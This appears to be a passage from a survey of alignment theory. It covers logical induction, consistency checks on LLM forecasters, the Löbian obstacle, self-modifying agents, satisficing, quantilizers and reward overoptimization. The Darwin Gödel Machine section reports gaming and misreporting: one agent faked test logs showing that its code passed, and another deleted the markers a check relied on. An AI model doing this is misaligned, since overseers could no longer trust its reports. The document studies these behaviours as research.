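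Oesterheld and colleagues propose judging an agent by what it learns over an endless series of choices. In each round the agent picks an option, estimates its reward and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also consults a list of *hypotheses*, which are programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
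- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. In those tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Their main example is a choice between a sure 0.6 and a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π (0 or 1). For the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit, standard decision theory can only recommend calculating it, which is probably infeasible. Suppose the agent faces this choice repeatedly, each time with a new digit. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and estimates its value at 0.6. This estimate is always exactly right, so no test can count against the hypothesis, and the agent's own estimate has to be at least 0.6 in all but finitely many rounds. To avoid overestimating, the agent must then earn 0.6 on average. If it cannot predict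 the digits, betting on them earns only about 0.5, so it has to take the sure payment almost every time.

The same reasoning solves a repeated version of the five-and-ten problem. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 bill and promises $10 is always right, so the agent cannot keep estimating that it will get $5. In the case with *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub>, the agent learns to take the guaranteed 1/2.

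The agent can run on a limited computer. Oesterheld and colleagues build it as an auction in which each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the balance of its account. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, and a small allowance lets them bid again later. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers.

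The guarantees again hold only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this and argue that no theory could tell people at what odds to bet on a particular unproved conjecture. For alignment, a more serious weakness is that the agent has to keep trying programs that predict high rewards, however bad their advice turns out to be. That is harmless if a mistake costs $5, but the hospital's agent cannot learn by installing every update described as safe.

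### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

The theory allows any finite number of inconsistent beliefs, so we need experiments to learn how inconsistent current AI systems are. Several groups have tested language models that forecast future events. Logic requires the probabilities that a candidate will win and will not win an election to add up to 1, so testers can find errors without waiting for the result. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed such tests for systems whose answers people cannot grade. They found that GPT-4 predicted sports records would move back and forth over time, although a record can only improve, and that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions.

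Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the Dutch book into a measurement. They wrote ten rules, generated 500 sets of related questions for each, and put every question to the model separately. They scored each set by the profit that a trader could guarantee against the model's answers. For a question with probability *p* and its opposite with probability *q*, the score is

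$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

which is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. They counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, about what a model gets for answering 50% and 60%. By the same measure, pricing two equivalent sentences at 0.5 and 0.7 scores about 0.04. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 56% of the checks on rephrased questions.

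More recent models still break the rules, to very different degrees. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including several from 2026, for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's next daily return. They calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities, which would be $0.10 for the prices 0.5 and 0.7. Each model's average ranged from $0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to $0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216.

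Part of this inconsistency seems to come from limited resources. The models answered each question in a separate session, without access to their other answers. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. The model lacked its answers to the related questions, and repeating a single question could not supply them. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out all the related answers each time.

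Telling GPT-OSS-120B that the user's phone battery was at 70% made its forecasts significantly less consistent, and some other irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Limited resources are a less convincing explanation here, because a model does not need much computation to ignore a remark about a phone battery. This looks more like a flaw from training.

Consistency is also easier to improve than accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule, the forecasts did not reliably satisfy the others or become more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasoning behind each forecast. For every question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite or a stricter version, and had GPT-5.1 research and answer each separately. They then trained a smaller model to read all the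 answers and reasoning together and revise the forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 new questions and compared it with simpler methods:

| Method | Change in squared error | Change in violations of rules about sums |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent set of numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the extra training | +4.0% | −100% |

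Two of the methods removed every violation, but one of them made the forecasts worse. Without the reasoning, the trained model reduced the error by only 2.7%, so most of its gain in accuracy came from combining evidence that GPT-5.1 had gathered in separate sessions.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training models directly against Dutch books, and lists logical induction among its predecessors. A model trained this way could learn to be consistent without learning anything about the world. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and rephrased questions. Rewarding accuracy avoids this problem, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that training on actual outcomes made forecasts more consistent even though consistency was not a target. But training on outcomes requires knowing them, and consistency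 checks are most useful for questions whose answers nobody can check yet.

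## Theory: trusting reasoning that cannot be checked in full

Suppose the hospital's AI agent, which installs an update only if the new code can never leak patient records, receives an update to itself. The new version is better at finding proofs, and it will decide which later updates to install. The old version is less capable, so it cannot simulate those decisions in advance and has to accept or reject its successor on more general grounds. An agent that keeps learning faces the same problem with its later self, whose conclusions it has not reached yet.

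### Trusting an aim without knowing the moves

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, were in a similar position. Yudkowsky explains in *Vingean reflection* that they did not know which moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply. But they knew how it searched the tree of possible moves, and could conclude that it would try to win and be good at it. *Vingean reflection*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, means reasoning in this way about a system whose exact outputs one cannot predict. People can also reason this way about their own thinking. A chess player who spends another minute on a move expects to use it trying to win, without knowing what thoughts they will have.

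Standard expected utility theory does not allow for this kind of reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant trace the difficulty to logical omniscience. If an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, and knows that its later self will choose rationally, then it also knows exactly what its later self will choose.

Formal proof lets an agent be sure of a general claim while unsure of the details. For example, a programmer can prove, without running a sorting program, that it always puts a list in order. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, grants that real agents are unlikely to act on proofs alone, but defends proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

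### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose both versions of the hospital's agent act only on proofs, and both use the same formal system *T*, a set of axioms and rules of inference. The new version will install an update *b* when it finds a proof in *T* that *b* is safe. Before handing over control, the old version wants to prove that everything its successor installs will be safe. To do that, it must prove that for every update *b*, if *T* proves "*b* is safe", then *b* really is safe.

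The old version already acts on proofs in *T*, so this looks like a small step. Löb's theorem, which also produced the self-fulfilling proof in the five-and-ten problem, rules it out. Let □*φ* mean "*T* proves *φ*", and let *T* ⊢ *φ* be the same claim made from outside the system. For any *T* that includes basic arithmetic,

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

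A proof system *T* can prove "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true" only when it can prove *φ*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a proof system being unable to trust its own proofs of a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

The theorem follows from a better-known result by Kurt Gödel, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

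1. Suppose *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*. Add to *T* the assumption that *φ* is false, and call the enlarged system *T*\*.
2. In *T*\*, *φ* is false, so *T*\* can prove that *T* does not prove *φ*.
3. If *T* does not prove *φ*, then adding "*φ* is false" to *T* creates no contradiction. *T*\* has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, *T*\* must be inconsistent. Assuming that *φ* is false therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that *T* proves *φ*.

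If the old version could prove that every statement provable in *T* is true, it could therefore prove that every update is safe, including one that mails the records to a stranger. A sound system cannot prove that an unsafe update is safe, so the old version has to reject a successor that reasons exactly as well as it does. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013.

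The old version can still approve a successor with weaker logic. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic. Let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T*<sub>0</sub> plus the axiom that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, let *T*<sub>2</sub> add the same axiom about *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that reasons in *T*<sub>5</sub> can approve a successor that reasons in *T*<sub>4</sub>, which can approve one that reasons in *T*<sub>3</sub>. Each successor can prove less than the agent before it, even if it runs faster. After five handovers, the agent reasons in *T*<sub>0</sub> and cannot approve another successor that acts on proofs in arithmetic.

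The same problem arises outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form statements about their own beliefs. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

### Repairs, and agents that put things off

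One fix is to let the successor think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent then has to judge only particular conclusions, rather than approve in advance everything its successor might conclude. For a self-modifying program, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. But the old version still controls every action, so it may become a bottleneck for a much faster successor.

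Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, and the agents' logic never falls below a chosen strength. But endless trust can go wrong in another way. In one example, there is an infinite line of agents, one for each day, and one of them has to press a button, no matter on which day. Each agent follows the rule "press the button unless I can prove that a later agent will".

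Suppose a button must be pressed eventually, and each day an agent decides whether to press it. The agent on day 1 trusts the reasoning of the agent on day 2, which will press the button unless it has proved that someone later will. The agent on day 1 concludes that the button will get pressed in either case, so it does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant present this *procrastination paradox* as the opposite danger to the Löbian obstacle. In their account, agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust them without a reason tend to be consistent but may put off a task forever.

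The paradox needs infinitely many days. If there is a last day, the agent on that day has no successor to leave the button to, so it presses it. This makes the paradox weak evidence that real systems will procrastinate. It is better evidence that a logic can permit an endless chain of trust and still prove something false, which is a serious defect in a logic meant for approving successors.

### What unlimited computing power would change

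If the old version of the hospital's agent had unlimited computing power and the new version did not, the old version could simulate the new one and would not need Vingean reflection. It also would not need the new version, since it could already find any proof that exists. Limited resources are the only reason that agents must trust reasoning they cannot follow.

The obstacle to *proving* that the trust is justified comes from Löb's theorem, which limits what *T* can prove, regardless of how long the proof is. An agent that could list every theorem of *T* in an instant would still not find one establishing that all the others are true, unless *T* were inconsistent. Giving the successor the same unlimited power would not help either, because no class of computing machines can answer every question about machines of its own class. The problem therefore comes only partly from limited resources.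 More computing power removes it when the successor is small enough to simulate, but not when the agent has to rely on a general proof about a reasoner like itself.

People trust colleagues who know more than they do without proving that the colleagues' reasoning is sound. This suggests dropping the demand for proof.

### Self-trust in logical inductors

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* similarly and tentatively suggests that a method of making heuristic estimates may be able to trust itself. A heuristic estimate is a quantitative best guess reached by reasoning that falls short of proof.

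Logical inductors, the agents that no efficient trader can exploit, do trust themselves in a precise sense. Let 𝔼<sub>*n*</sub>[*X*] be the inductor's expected value on day *n* for an unknown quantity *X*, and let *f*(*n*) be some later day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_n[X] \approx \mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}[X]\big]$$

and that the approximation becomes exact as *n* grows. The inductor does not expect its estimate to move in any particular direction. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting from the predictable change.

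Satisfying this equation does not by itself amount to trust. Suppose an agent gives a statement a 50% probability and expects to be certain of the wrong answer tomorrow. Its expected future probability is still 50%, so it satisfies the equation even though it thinks its later self will be wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that its later self will give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement at least about 90% now. The theorem lets the inductor consult its future probabilities only to limited precision, because exact access would allow paradoxes, such as a statement that is true only if its own future probability is below 50%.

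These theorems cover an agent's own later beliefs, which come from the same program after more thinking, but not the beliefs of a successor with a different design. They are also only about beliefs, and an agent could trust its later beliefs but still want to change how it acts on them.

### When an agent has no wish to rewrite itself

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts another agent, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify the other's choices given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. Safety properties that do not tile may not last, because a capable agent might remove them.

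Common decision theories fail to tile. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, someone who can predict the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, being the kind of agent that pays is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times \$100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times \$10 = \$45$$

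Once the coin lands heads, an ordinary agent sees only a $10 loss and refuses to pay. If it could edit its own code before the flip, it would make itself pay.

Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT) avoids this conflict. A UDT agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once and so has no later decision to trust.

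The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately and has to predict its other choices, which can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that its other choice is green is *q*, the expected value of green is $10*q* and that of red is $5(1 − *q*). It therefore picks red whenever *q* is below one third, and may end up with $5 instead of $10.

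The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* assumes that such coordination problems do not arise. It then shows that, for any self-modifying action *a<sub>m</sub>*,

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a_m] \;\le\; \max_{a \text{ not self-modifying}} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a]$$

where *u* is the agent's utility. The agent can always do at least as well by leaving itself alone. It does not have to know what it will do later, only that it will follow UDT 1.0, so its trust resembles that of Deep Blue's programmers.

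But the theorem still assumes some logical omniscience. The agent must know or overestimate the value of its best later response before it knows which response that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and concede that it almost violates the principle that the agent cannot predict its successor. The theorem also relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about its own expectations, and it permits only modifications that change a single response and do not trigger other modifications.

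Logical induction is a natural replacement for omniscience, but it fits UDT poorly. A UDT agent defers to its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has not yet done much computation.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption by letting the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by up to ε. The error passes through the proof without growing, so the agent might prefer to modify itself, but by no more than ε. The paper then uses the learning agent of Oesterheld and colleagues, which keeps testing programs that promise high rewards. Over many rounds, the average error goes to zero:

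$$\frac{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \cdots + \varepsilon_T}{T} \to 0$$

An average can go to zero even if the mistakes never stop, as when an agent makes a bad error in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A single bad modification may be permanent. But the agent does not have to try irreversible modifications to learn their value, because the proof assumes that making a modification is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way without it. In practice, an agent might not know whether this assumption is true.

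The result has other conditions. One version requires the agent's choices in different situations to be statistically independent. Another replaces this with a condition the agent can check for itself, but the agent may then settle on a policy that is not the best one. A third needs neither condition if the agent commits to keep trying every combination of choices, less and less often. All three cover an agent that changes one response and keeps its existing beliefs. The paper leaves open what happens when a successor forms its own beliefs, as the hospital's new version would.

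*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It argues that the main thing a self-improving system lacks is an accurate model of how it processes inputs, makes mistakes and responds to changes in itself.

### Tests in place of proofs

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will increase its expected utility. Nobody has found a way to prove this for most useful changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which might help one agent and confuse another, depending on how the underlying model was trained and on the agent's task. More time to search for proofs would not settle whether the tool helps without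 information about the model and its tasks.

Their system replaces proofs with tests. It starts with one simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code, and repeats a cycle:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favoring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
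3. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Weak agents stay in the archive because their features may be useful later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse when the agent that writes the changes stayed the same, and when every agent had to build on the latest version instead of drawing on the archive. The language model never changed, so all the gains came from better tools and procedures around it.

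Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better at coding will also be better at improving itself. This is plausible because editing its own code is a coding task. But the scores measure what an agent can do and provide little evidence about whether it will do what its designers intended.

The researchers also describe agents that faked their test logs. One agent never ran the testing tool but wrote fake output showing that its code had passed, then carried on as if it had. When the researchers set the system to work on this fault, they scored it with a check that relied on special markers in the logs. One agent removed the markers, which defeated the check without fixing the fault. An overseer with unlimited time could have rerun every test and compared the results with the logs. A protection that takes less work is to keep the check where the agent cannot edit it.

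Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how the archive worked or how the system picked parents. Other designs leave less fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the promise of its whole line of descendants, as an approximation to Schmidhuber's ideal. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), even the procedure for making modifications can be modified in Hyperagents and Gödel Agent. A flaw in that procedure could then affect every later version.

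Proofs may still be practical for narrower claims. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that every change a system makes to itself should come with a proof, and argues that progress in verification and language models makes this worth reconsidering. Proving that the hospital's new version never opens an outside network connection would not require the old version to prove its own logic sound, so Löb's theorem would not prevent it. The theorem becomes an obstacle again if the new version later approves further changes by its own proofs, unless a fixed checker outside the system examines each one.

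## Theory: stopping at good enough

An agent that cannot prove which of its options is best can still look for one that is good enough. In Simon's satisficing, the agent sets a threshold, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it. Simon called the threshold an aspiration level, and let it rise when acceptable options were easy to find and fall when they were not.

### Why an agent would stop early

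Suppose a family is selling a house. Each week brings one offer, equally likely to fall anywhere between $300,000 and $400,000, and each week of waiting costs $2,000. Let *t* be the family's threshold, measured from 0 at the lowest offer to 1 at the highest, and let *c* be the weekly cost as a share of the $100,000 range. Another week is worth waiting for if the average improvement it brings is larger than *c*, so the best threshold is the point where the two are equal:

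$$\int_t^1 (x-t)\,dx = \frac{(1-t)^2}{2} = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = 1-\sqrt{2c}$$

Here *c* is 0.02 and *t* is 0.8, so the family should take the first offer of at least $380,000. If waiting cost only $20 a week, the threshold would be $398,000. If waiting were free, they would hold out for $400,000, and the reason to stop early would be gone. (Simon's rule demands less than this calculation, because the family can pick a threshold without knowing how likely each offer is.)

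A designer may want an agent to stop at a good enough option even with unlimited resources to search for a better one. The score that ranks the agent's options may leave out something people care about, and the highest-scoring option may be the one that exploits this omission the most.

### Which of the acceptable options?

Suppose the hospital asks an AI agent to bring the average wait for a scan below ten days, and the agent can think of four plans.

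| Plan | Average wait | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrange appointment slots | 12 days | No |
| Open in the evenings | 9 days | Yes |
| Remind patients of their appointments | 8 days | Yes |
| Delete the oldest requests | 2 days | Yes |

A maximizer deletes the requests. A satisficer takes the first acceptable plan it examines. It opens in the evenings if it works down the table and deletes the requests if it works up. If it searches in random order, it has a one-in-three chance of choosing the harmful plan. With a stricter target of five days, deleting the requests would be the only acceptable plan.

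An agent with unlimited computing power sees all four plans at once, so it has no search order and needs some other rule for choosing among the three that pass. A commenter on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) pointed out that a satisficer faces a tie whenever two options pass, while a maximizer rarely faces an exact tie. Human managers would probably think of evening hours long before deleting requests. Much of the safety of human satisficing may come from this search order, and giving an agent a threshold does not give it the same order.

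### Satisficers that become maximizers or seek power

Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to modify itself has an easy way to meet its target, which is to become a maximizer. If *U* is the agent's utility, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{the agent maximizes } U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{the agent satisfices } U]$$

because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes does not. So if any plan is good enough, handing control to a maximizer is usually good enough too. When the plan is complicated and the handover is simple, the agent may find the handover first.

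One commenter described a case where a satisficer must become a maximizer to meet its target. An agent that wants an average of nine paperclips appears on a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and then ten if it refuses the nine. As a satisficer, the agent knows it would accept the nine, so it expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below its target. As a maximizer, it would wait for the ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. It therefore rewrites itself as a maximizer before the toss. An agent that follows updateless decision theory would not need to rewrite itself, but it would commit in advance to the maximizer's plan.

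The argument applies only if the agent can change itself or build another agent, and if nobody else penalizes it for being a maximizer. If the agent can already meet its target without handing over to a maximizer, it must also come across that option before it finds another acceptable plan. In such cases, Armstrong's inequality shows that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximizer, but not that it would want to.

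Other commenters suggested putting the limit in the utility function. Armstrong's satisficer needs only an expected nine paperclips, so it would accept a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of making 10<sup>101</sup>. An agent that places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth would reject that gamble and make nine. But this agent is still a maximizer with a cap, and it can always become a little more certain that it has nine. Armstrong worries that such agents would count their paperclips obsessively.

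*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises a different concern, which doesn't require the agent to modify itself. In its example, the video game character Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Death is worth the most in only two of the six possible orders, so a maximizer survives in the other four. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 points also survives two-thirds of the time, averaged over the six orders.

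Their theorem covers any decision procedure that is *retargetable*. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes, such as death and survival. Suppose that swapping the values of outcomes can turn every goal that makes the agent favor *A* into *n* different goals that make it favor *B*, and that no two starting goals lead to the same new one. Then at least *n* times as many goals favor *B* as favor *A*. Staying alive and gaining resources keep more outcomes within reach, so most goals favor them.

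The theorem requires the agent's choice to follow its goal. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a procedure that always takes the same action whatever its goal, and so is not retargetable. A satisficer that always tries familiar options first is partly like this, so the theorem may not apply to it. The agent also has to be competent enough to reach the outcomes it selects, since a Pac-Man that moves at random usually dies early. The theorem also counts every rearrangement of values, including goals that no developer would choose. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems fail to establish the tendency toward power that arguments for existential risk from AI rely on.

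### Quantilizers

Both concerns are weaker if the agent prefers ordinary options among those that are good enough. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed building in this preference with a *quantilizer*. The designer supplies a *base distribution*, a trusted source of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their weights. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this as a formal version of satisficing.

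Let *γ*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/*q*, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

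$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times what the base distribution would cause. The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful.

Suppose one in a million plans that human managers would adopt is catastrophic, and *q* is 1%. The top 1% of a million typical plans is 10,000 plans. At worst, the catastrophic plan is among them, and the quantilizer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it. A maximizer would pick it every time if it had the highest score.

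No other rule that guarantees this bound for every kind of harm achieves a higher expected utility, because such a rule can make an action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the quantilizer already gives the best actions that full increase. MIRI also suggests that a quantilizer can avoid Armstrong's problem. Building a maximizer may be a good way to meet a target, but a quantilizer will rarely do it if people almost never do.

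The bound doesn't depend on the agent being slow or weak, since a designer can set *q* to 1% on any computer. *Best-of-n sampling* is a closely related method that is easy to run. A language model writes *n* answers, and a scoring program selects the best. An answer can be selected only if the model writes it, so no answer becomes more than *n* times as likely as it would be in a single sample. But both methods give up much of what a very capable system could offer. If only one in a billion of the plans people might try would cure a disease, a quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a billion to find such a plan reliably, and the bound then allows a billion times the base risk.

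### Where the bound gives little protection

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that the most people should expect of highly capable agents is behavior that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time. A 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe might meet that standard for a single choice, but an agent that makes 10,000 such choices a day could cause one catastrophe a day on average.

Repetition is even more dangerous when the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose the hospital's agent writes software one line at a time and quantilizes each line separately. Each line could be one that programmers often write, yet together the lines could copy patient records to an outside server. If the harm requires three particular lines, the bound is 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times the base risk. If the base risk is one in a million, the bound is a probability of 1, which rules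 out nothing. Quantilizing the whole program at once brings the factor back to 100, but the agent can then choose only from the top 1% of complete programs that people would write, instead of from the top 1% at every line.

Faults in the base distribution also weaken the bound. If 1% of the managers' plans are catastrophic instead of one in a million, a quantilizer with a *q* of 1% might choose only catastrophic plans. In practice the base distribution would probably be a model trained to imitate people, and such a model can make mistakes that no person would.

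A quantilizer is about as safe as the people it copies when harm is unrelated to the score, but the risk rises by the full factor of 1/*q* when harmful plans score highest. Deleting requests produces the shortest waits, so this plan stays in the top fraction however small *q* becomes. If one plan in a million deletes requests and *q* is also one in a million, the quantilizer always deletes them.

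Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identified another condition. Suppose an action's true value is its stated score *U* plus an unstated part that the designer left out. If the unstated part averages at least −*k* in human demonstrations and is never above *c*, then

$$\text{expected true value} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

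where 𝔼<sub>*Q*</sub>[*U*] is the quantilizer's expected score. Without the cap *c*, the guarantee disappears. Ordinary human actions might do great unnoticed harm that equally great unnoticed benefits cancel out, and a quantilizer could keep the harm and lose the benefits.

Carey tested the method on three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. One score rewarded a car for moving right when the real aim was to reach the finish, one rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and one counted pinball points won by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers were networks that imitated only the best-scoring human plays. They beat ordinary optimizers on the true objective in all three games, but most of that advantage came from copying people. Quantilizing did much better than imitating all the plays only in the hopping game, with a *q* of 1%. It did somewhat worse in the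 other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

### When weak optimization is safer than strong

A flawed score can be a good guide among ordinary options and a terrible one at the extremes. A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible answers:

| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Flawed score |
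|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score ranks the two common answers correctly and gives the rare bad one slightly too much. Applying best-of-*n* sampling to these numbers shows what happens as selection gets stronger:

| Answers sampled | Average score | Average true quality | Chance of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
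| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.640 | 0.400 | Almost 100% |

Selecting from four samples mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, but selecting from a hundred mostly finds the bad answer. This is *overoptimization*, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure falls. Under the resource test, the problem appears when the AI's limit is removed.

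Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then optimize a language model for its score. To have a true score to compare with, Gao and colleagues let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges, and trained other reward models on its judgments. They measured how far optimization moved the language model's answers from where they started, using a quantity called KL divergence. For best-of-*n* sampling, the change in the gold score followed

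$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back where it began at twice that value. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall over longer distances.

Larger language models gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance, so in this experiment the more capable models did not overoptimize more at a given distance. Penalizing distance during training did not measurably improve the gold score at each distance, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

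How far it is safe to optimize depends on how much the judges have told the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the task as choosing among answers whose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The gain over an average answer is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons the judges made, and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and nobody can reliably pick out the best of the answers that no judge has seen. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit and may make the result worse.

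Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model they found the number of samples, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. The peak grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, even when random noise reversed a third of the judgments. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log *M* fitted almost as well, but either way the returns from more data diminish quickly. Developers also cannot find the peak this way, because they have no gold score.

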